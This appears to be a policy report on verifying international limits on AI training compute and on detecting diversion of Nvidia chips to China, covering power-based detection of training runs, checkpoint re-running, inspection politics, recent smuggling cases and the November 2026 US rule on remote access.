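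But the approach depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second snippets of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. It still raised the alarm for undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a checker who tested it that way would have concluded that it was working. Ninety seconds of cheating during the recording would be enough to conceal the hidden training, so inspectors would need to know exactly what the chip was doing while they recorded it.

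Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. Fitting a probe to each of a million chips would be an enormous job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider a single meter on a building's main supply. Thousands of chips training together compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm that a meter can follow with two readings a second. In simulations, their method identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time.

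An operator can make the rhythm less regular by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme version of this went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, a model trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same standard. These results are encouraging, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed them with a meter at a real one.

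All three detection experiments tested for training at a site or on a chip that should have been doing something else. They don't help much with detecting an operator who pauses a declared training run for two weeks and trains a different model, since both runs look like training.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

The checker can test whether the operator trained the model it declared by repeating part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*. The operator hands over its code, data and checkpoints under seal. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on a trusted cluster and sees whether the first leads to the second. The checker can test inference in the same way, by repeating a random sample of answers.

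Checking a small random sample of logged segments can be enough to detect false ones. If 2% of the segments are false, each random check has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 150 checks all miss is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the checker has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In general, this probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the false share and *n* the number of checks. A smaller false share requires more checks, but a longer log with the same false share needs hardly any more.

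| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Dividing the log into more segments reduces the computation needed to check it, as long as the same share of segments is false. If the run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 segments, repeating 150 of them would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for 39 days. With 100,000 segments, repeating 150 would take four days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

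The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which segments the checker will choose, and that a check always recognises a false segment. If checks recognise false segments only half the time, the chance that 150 checks will find at least one falls from 95% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that honest segments always pass. Large training jobs don't repeat exactly, because tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic add up, so the checker has to tolerate some variation. If 1% of honest segments still fail, an honest operator has a 78% chance of failing at least one of the 150 checks.

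Most importantly, an operator may be able to cheat by falsifying far fewer than 2% of the segments. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator joins the records of two different training runs and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join. With 10,000 segments, 150 random checks would find it only 1.5% of the time. The remedy is to run a test that takes little computation on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the model's numbers. Several other forgeries fail if the checker chooses the order of the training data at random, because the operator can't arrange the data in advance to produce a particular result. But researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and an operator could also hide a trick in the training code.

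Sampling tests whether the entries in the log are true, but it cannot detect a secret run that the operator never logged, because that run has no segments to check. Baker and colleagues therefore pair re-running with power sensors. Once the checker has confirmed that the declared work really happened, it can use the power readings to look for computing time that the log doesn't account for.

### How soon could this work?

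Harack and colleagues' main conclusion is that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. An agreement to pool resources, such as a joint research institute, would be verifiable today because the members would see what their own institution was doing. They expect rules about data-centre computation to become verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes for these rules combines simple monitoring devices in each data centre with a "mutually verified data centre", where both sides have inspected the hardware and software and can run confidential tests. This is roughly what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster.

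They blame politics as well as technology for the poor prospects for rules about AI in weapons, and conclude that research and policy decisions made now will determine which agreements are possible later. To keep their conclusions robust, they make some assumptions that favour cheaters, including rapid progress in algorithms. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

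The 2026 experiments support part of this, showing that power sensors can recognise training and that disguising it takes substantial resources. But one H200 on a test bench is very different from a hostile government's data centre, and "serious effort" would require more than the present level of funding. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for the best-known family of monitoring devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms of all kinds after an announcement in 2025. By comparison, Google's Omaha site alone costs about $9 billion.

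### What inspections give away

Better technology may not be enough, because the inspected state worries about what else the inspectors will learn. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and strategy, gives the example of the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted on-site inspections because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union saw each visit as an opportunity for espionage. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

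According to the essay, the figures three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. A government would face the same sort of choice if it learned that its meters could miss 5.9% of a data centre's capacity.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to be confident that its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and distinctive. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may also see a company's valuable processes.

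An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.

One reply is that technology can give inspectors the answers they need without revealing secrets. Trusted clusters and Confidential Computing are meant to do this. The essay calls the property "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Baker and colleagues add safeguards from nuclear inspections. Monitoring devices would have no internet connection, inspectors would read them on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could take some of them apart to look for hidden functions.

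According to the essay, it is conjecture that such filtering would work against a hostile state. A long series of innocent "pass" results might still show how often a company starts a new experiment, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the data and analyse it in five years with better AI.

Probes that measure electric current may also expose a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to reconstruct the structure of AI models and even their weights, the numbers that a developer most wants to protect. A probe sensitive enough to catch a well-disguised training run may therefore be sensitive enough to steal secrets from a developer who is complying. A meter on the building's supply that takes two readings a second should reveal much less, but it would also miss more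 violations. Verification is still possible, but states may well choose instruments that are worse than the best available to limit this risk.

### Inspections without an accuser

The right to request a challenge inspection is of little use if states are afraid to exercise it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. Under their proposal, which grew out of a workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, a new international body would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and any data that companies volunteered. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. States could still request inspections, and the most important sites would receive routine visits.

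The design is based on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two parties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors in almost half of cases, and institutions used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states did. Hiring would be difficult, though, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

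Automatic triggers would make false alarms a much bigger problem. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip, and at that rate 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 an hour. A sensible system would respond only when the monitors on thousands of chips gave alarms together. The simulated building meter had a much lower false-alarm rate, 0.1% for a day's observation, but across 1,000 data centres that would still cause about one unjustified inspection a day. The Uppsala proposal relies mainly on coarser data, such as electricity and export records, which would probably produce more false alarms.

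Somebody would therefore have to decide how unusual a pattern must be to trigger an inspection, a question Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. A government could no longer protect an ally by refusing to accuse it, but it could argue for a very high threshold when the parties wrote the rules.

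## How have violations of chip export rules been discovered?

American officials, foreign police, journalists and investors have spent several years trying to find out where Nvidia's chips go after a sale, although nobody has yet inspected a data centre under an AI treaty. They are looking for *diversion*, the movement of legally bought chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. The main official tool is the *end-use check*, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that the goods are in the declared place and are being used as declared. In the best-documented cases, suspicion usually started with something other than a check, such as an anonymous tip or a laboratory examination, and officials often needed a year or more to act on it.

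### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming firm 7Road, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had become Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia and had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, by a Bloomberg count cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

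The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible diversion. The department disclosed this only on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Justice Department that Business Today summarised.

Singapore's police and customs opened their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. That month they raided 22 premises and charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end users of some servers. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that an anonymous tip-off had prompted the raids and that no foreign government had asked for them. It isn't clear whether the same tip led the police to Megaspeed.

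The United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately for about four months. Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers carried out an end-use check at the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Alice Huang, then a senior executive at Megaspeed (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang), was present. Singapore's police interviewed her and impounded her passport the same day.

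Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list. Nvidia calls this step voluntary, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Megaspeed was not then on the *Entity List*, the US list of organisations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a licence, and Nvidia says it had received no formal warning. But a New York Times report, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, claims that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, from third parties or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given it permission. If the report is right, a group under investigation in two countries was still receiving new chips in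 early 2026.

The June check is unlikely to have shown where the servers were, because police in Singapore can question executives and read invoices but can't count machines in another country. The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the machines had then gone elsewhere. They asked the United States and the destination countries for records. They particularly wanted information from Supermicro, an American server maker, but Singapore's home affairs ministry says the company gave only "limited cooperation". The ministry says Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025, and several times from September, but got little help.

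In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations about the servers. They gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, and she left the country. The chips may still have left Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so the police were looking for false declarations under Singapore's own law. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

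Journalists and investors worked largely from public documents. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China. In May 2026 Culper Research, a small New York firm, published a 40-page report. CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* lists the report's sources as interviews with employees of Chinese companies, corporate filings in Singapore and Malaysia, and social media posts. As a *short seller*, Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it would profit if investors believed the report.

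Megaspeed's filings were odd. Its balance sheet grew from about $33 million to $3 billion during 2024, largely because of $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from a source the accounts did not identify. Culper also spoke to a former senior Nvidia employee, who called the Megaspeed relationship "the tip of the iceberg". But IBTimes UK's *Megaspeed Was Just 'The Tip of The Iceberg'* points out that the financing questions did not establish that any chips had been diverted. Data-centre companies often take large prepayments from customers, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. A legitimate company growing quickly in the AI boom could have had similar accounts.

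Even Megaspeed's internal records leave the central question open. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware (*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, AsiaOne, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). One entry, under an agreement with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. At about $3.5 million each, these were probably Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would make nearly 32,000 Blackwells, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks.

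Yet the records do not show hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power. Until recently, US rules did not fully cover Chinese firms that rented chips in overseas data centres. A payment from Alibaba's subsidiary to Megaspeed could therefore reflect either a lawful rental or smuggling, and an investigator has to find the server racks to determine which.

BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The press had already reported that US intelligence suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, which China denies. The joint statement a week earlier had confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, and neither government appears to have charged them since. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. AP reports that in December 2025 the company said there was "no evidence" of illicit exports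 to China, and that it has now hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A reliable census could answer many of the questions that the filings and contracts leave open, but prosecutors in another case say a count of servers was faked.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted three people connected with Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, formerly general manager of its Taiwanese business; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The indictment covers about $2.5 billion of server sales to an intermediary in South-East Asia. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Cenly Chen And Why Is Nvidia's Former Executive Jay Puri* describes the whole sum as sales to buyers in China, but prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth was diverted.

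In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team checked on a customer and recorded 2,107 servers, which would have held nearly 17,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at dummies that didn't work and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

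Commerce Department officials planned an inspection that December. According to the indictment, a recording from the day before shows Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

These allegations bear on Scher and Thiergart's scheme, in which inspectors visit a data centre and count its chips. Counting boxes and reading their labels doesn't show what is inside them. Switching on a random sample of the servers would probably have exposed the dummies, and arriving without notice would have left less time to change any stickers. Supermicro's auditors don't seem to have had the seals and cameras that the scheme includes, though treaty inspectors would face a more capable opponent than a broker.

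The case has produced one guilty plea and no trial verdict. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November 2026, which obliges him to testify if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

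It isn't clear what first made investigators suspicious. The planned inspection suggests they had doubts by December 2025, although officials also make routine checks.

### The Lui case and other prosecutions

In the Lui case of October 2026, US authorities arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. He faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Little is publicly known about how investigators found the alleged shipments.

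Other American prosecutions show more clearly how violations can escape a check of the documents. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States. Neither country required a licence at the time (the rules changed in November 2026), so even a careful customs officer would have had little reason to stop the shipment. In a case in Tampa, Florida, the supposed buyer was a property company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. The shipping papers mattered less in that case than the obvious question of why a property company would want specialised AI processors.

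EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have so far led to some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The joint statement of November 2026 gives a larger total of 17 defendants in six investigations. Most of what the public knows about smuggling routes still consists of prosecutors' allegations.

### The TSMC chip inside Huawei's processor

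The discovery that relied least on paperwork came from examining a processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study how they were made, found a chip manufactured by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei. The finding became public in October 2024. American rules had in effect barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

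A teardown like this can show where a chip was made because every factory leaves traces in its products. Technicians open the package, expose the silicon and compare its features under a microscope with those of chips whose origin they know. The result doesn't depend on the honesty of the manufacturer or the buyer. But the teardown did not show how Huawei had obtained the chip. To find that out, someone had to compare the design with TSMC's orders.

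The design matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. It said it had not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, and Reuters reported in April that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design.

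The laboratory quickly identified the chip once it had one, but Chinese companies had been ordering the 910B since at least August 2023. Most of the chips may well have left the factory before any outsider examined the inside of a processor.

The same technique would be much less useful for detecting smuggled Nvidia chips. A TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor is suspicious wherever it is found, but a smuggled Nvidia chip is physically identical to a legal one. The evidence is its location, so an investigator first has to find it in China. The investigator may then be able to trace it to the original buyer by its serial number, if nobody has removed it.

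### Who noticed first, and how long it took

| Case | First known detector | Delay before action | Scale | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | US Commerce Department's monitoring systems, 2024 | 6 to 18 months to the end-use check; two to three years to the Entity List | At least $4.6 billion of hardware imported; amount diverted, if any, unknown | Under investigation in two countries; no known charges |
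| Singapore server fraud | Anonymous tip-off | Up to about two years from the alleged false statements to charges | 22 premises raided | Three men charged in February 2025 |
| Supermicro | Unclear | Seven months from the allegedly faked count to the indictment | $2.5 billion in sales; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Lui | Unclear | Unclear | More than $300 million alleged | Arrested |
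| TSMC–Huawei | TechInsights, a private laboratory | At least a year on the market before discovery; three months more to the Entity List | Nearly three million chips, by one estimate | Sophgo on the Entity List; it denies supplying Huawei |

The table's second column includes only what is publicly known. Satellites, intercepted messages and insiders may have contributed more than it suggests, because intelligence agencies rarely announce what they have noticed and prosecutors may keep an informant's role secret for years. But no routine visit is known to have raised the first suspicion in any of these cases. The visits to Megaspeed and to Supermicro's customer came after the chips had been sold, and in the second case prosecutors say the visitors were deceived.

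Such delays would be far too long for enforcing a limit on training runs. Seventeen months passed between the end-use check at Megaspeed and the company's addition to the Entity List, which is enough time for five consecutive 90-day training runs.

### How much diversion goes unseen?

Estimates of the total differ widely. The Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the deals, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. At that rate, the total for a year would be $4 billion. Culper believes that China accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, which would be over $30 billion of the more than $150 billion Nvidia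 earned from compute that year.

But the two figures measure different things. The Financial Times counted hardware sold in China, while Culper combined illegal diversion with sales to South-East Asian intermediaries, some of which may have rented computing power to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress forecasts that renting will outweigh smuggling by at least four to one in 2027. If the same was true in 2025, renting would explain much of the gap between $4 billion and $30 billion, and neither source would have to be badly wrong about smuggling.

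In July 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and it had earlier dismissed Anthropic's claims about smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars as "tall tales". But on 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang agreed under oath in a closed interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman who took part. Huang said in his prepared statement for the interview that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any Nvidia chips. Two days after the interview, he acknowledged the smuggling in public for the first time, according to NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026).

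Smuggling at the rate the Financial Times reported would be insignificant as a share of Nvidia's sales, at under 3%, but it would matter much more for a limit on compute. The newspaper found servers on sale in China for about $489,000 each. If each held eight B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, and 13,000 are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Smuggling at this rate could therefore supply a forbidden training run every quarter.

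It is tempting to add up the known cases instead, but the sum says little about the total without an estimate of how often smugglers get caught:

total diversion = detected diversion ÷ share detected

If investigators have found $1 billion worth of diverted chips, the total could be $2 billion or $20 billion, depending on whether they catch half of all diversion or a twentieth. We can't tell from the known cases which is closer. The undetected schemes probably also differ from the detected ones, since smugglers who are careless or fall out with their partners are easier to catch.

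The number of smuggling schemes, including undiscovered ones, can be estimated by comparing two independent samples, as ecologists do to count animals. If prosecutors knew of six schemes and journalists knew of five, with three on both lists, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 3, or ten, of which two would be undiscovered. But this works only if the two groups search independently, and journalists write about prosecutions while officials read newspapers. If all five of the journalists' schemes had come from prosecutors' files, the estimate would be six, even if there were sixty.

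The dollar figures are also hard to add up. For Megaspeed alone, the published totals include $2 billion in purchases, $4.6 billion in imports and $13.3 billion in contracts. These totals overlap, and none of them is the amount diverted. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, gave a more precise figure in August 2026, when they alleged that 74 of 130 servers in one case had entered China. That is 57%, but the prosecutors examined those servers because they already suspected the people involved, so it is not a reliable estimate for South-East Asian sales in general. Inspectors could get a much better estimate by visiting a random sample of buyers and switching on the machines.

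## What can chip sellers and cloud firms check and report?

The companies that make, sell and operate AI chips hold much of the information that investigators in the smuggling cases had to piece together. Nvidia knows which buyers it supplied, and a data centre's owner knows who rents its machines. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required these companies to ask many more questions about who ends up with the computing power. Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips are.

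### What each company sees

A chip usually passes through several companies. Nvidia designs it, TSMC manufactures it, and another firm sometimes packages and tests it. A server maker such as Supermicro builds it into a machine, which a reseller may then sell to the operator of a data centre.

| Company | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Its direct buyers, serial numbers, requests for repairs and software | Resales by those buyers |
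| Manufacturer | The design, the quantity and the company that placed the order | The company that will use the chips |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which machine, and the delivery address | Whether the machine stays there |
| Reseller | The next buyer and how it pays | What that buyer does with the machines |
| Data-centre operator | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | The customer's real owners and, often, what it is computing |

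The operator can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer could have done, without reading any code. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so it can't have reached 10^26 FLOP on that operator's machines. But the customer may also be renting from five other operators, and none of them would know the total.

Smugglers exploit the gaps between these companies. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Each seller further up the chain has accurate paperwork for its own sale.

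Unusual routes are weak evidence, because chips often travel for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes research by C4ADS, an American non-profit, which found that some chips went from Taiwan to Hong Kong through Vietnam. Vietnam's testing facilities make such a trip easy to explain. Some shipments in the C4ADS data also had suspiciously round values and no entry for weight, freight or insurance. A carrier or customs broker would be much more likely than Nvidia to notice these irregularities.

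CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed linking these records by requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. The November rule does part of this.

### The rule of November 2026

US rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, including their branches outside China, but did not restrict renting the chips in the same way. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for companies that could not buy the chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that remote access supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute.

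The new interim rule is in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.

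The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier to a data centre in Norway needs a licence if the Norwegian operator will rent enough computing power to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect service, such as when a Singaporean customer rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

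The licence requirement also covers chips already in place. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever has the hardware must get the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

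A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. In the first five countries, American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review (2026) says the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That list does not include serial numbers, so if an investigator later finds a chip in Shenzhen, a monthly report may show that a company received 500 chips of the same model, but not that the chip was one of them.

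That exemption does not cover renting. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence but still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

The other notable exemption is for recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to rank products and posts. A data centre may provide unlimited computing power to a Chinese company for this purpose, as long as the company uses it for nothing else and the supplier files a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. But the same chips can train both recommenders and language models, and no one can tell from a rental contract which kind a customer is training. The power sensors described earlier might be able to distinguish the two, but the published experiments did not test this.

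For manufacturers, the rule addresses a problem exposed when a TSMC chip was found in Huawei's processor. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the new rule removes some ways of showing this when the designer is Chinese or based in another country of concern. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that even a Chinese company ordering a phone chip from TSMC may now need a licence. If an unfamiliar designer can't place an order without approval, TSMC no longer has to judge whether that designer is a front for Huawei.

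McGuire supports the rule but says it leaves a large gap because it doesn't apply inside the United States. He predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Malaysia to northern Virginia.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s.

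The published estimates are close to this. TechCrunch's figure is 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and McGuire's is about 800, although 800 would exceed the threshold by 5%. An older rule would have let companies export up to 1,700 advanced chips to some countries without an ordinary licence, which WilmerHale notes is more than twice the new threshold. The calculation agrees, since 1,700 chips at 15,800 TPP each come to about 26.9 million TPP, or 2.2 times the new threshold.

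McGuire equates the limit to 200 of the most advanced Blackwells, which implies 60,000 TPP for each. If one Blackwell equals two and a half H100s, the ratio used earlier, the limit is about 300 Blackwells. Either number would fill only three or four of the racks Megaspeed ordered, and its order was for 440 racks.

The threshold is very low compared with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach. In about 38 days, they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

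A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of many operators. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as though they were one. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 46 such rentals, and connecting them for a single training run should make them count as linked. But each operator would see only its own rental, and would have to find out about the other 45.

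### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS has the legal power to control exports of goods, software and technology, but it is doubtful whether this power covers a foreign company renting out computing time. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that it did not, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so BIS has now extended its controls to these rentals by regulation, although it apparently thought this needed a statute.

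The rule seems legally strongest for new shipments. BIS has long blocked shipments to buyers who would put the goods to forbidden uses, and running a data centre that serves Chinese companies is arguably one more such use. The rule looks weaker for chips already abroad. To cover them, BIS has to call a change of customer a "transfer" of the chips, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition would require existing data centres to get a licence.

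BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal, because the older rules required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It says companies that broke those rules should now come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions about past deployments "contestable". McGuire thinks that under BIS's reading, the agency could pursue Megaspeed over rentals without proving that any chip went to China.

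A foreign operator that might win in court would still have good reason to obey, because operators that don't get a licence face "future export restrictions" and few AI data centres can do without American chips. Congress may also settle the legal question. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills attached to this year's defence bill, contains provisions against remote access, and Nvidia says it supports giving the rule an explicit basis in law.

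### Asking the customer

The rule's threshold matters only if someone knows who the customers are. In a *know-your-customer check*, a seller tries to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Under the new rule, a supplier must also find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the supplier ships without a licence, it must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

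"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say that if a data centre won't answer the supplier, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day and the National Law Review instead describe the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A cautious supplier would hold the shipment in either case.

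These questions would have been enough to stop the sale in Tampa, where the supposed buyer of specialised AI processors was a property company. They work less well against a prepared buyer. Most of the answers come from the data centre's operator, who wants the chips, and the operator relies on information from customers, who want the computing time. C4ADS found that shell companies accounted for the largest category of smuggling it examined. A server maker in California can read Singapore's company register, but it can't easily discover that a listed director is acting for somebody in Beijing.

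### Measuring where a chip is

*Location verification* relies less on the customer's word. The most widely discussed version measures how quickly a chip replies to a message:

1. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key and that nobody recorded it in advance.
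4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server. In general:

greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Delays in the equipment, indirect cable routes and the time needed to compute the signature all make the chip look further away than it is. A cheat can add to the delay but can't send a signal faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the key is nearby, while a slow one doesn't prove whether it is near or far.

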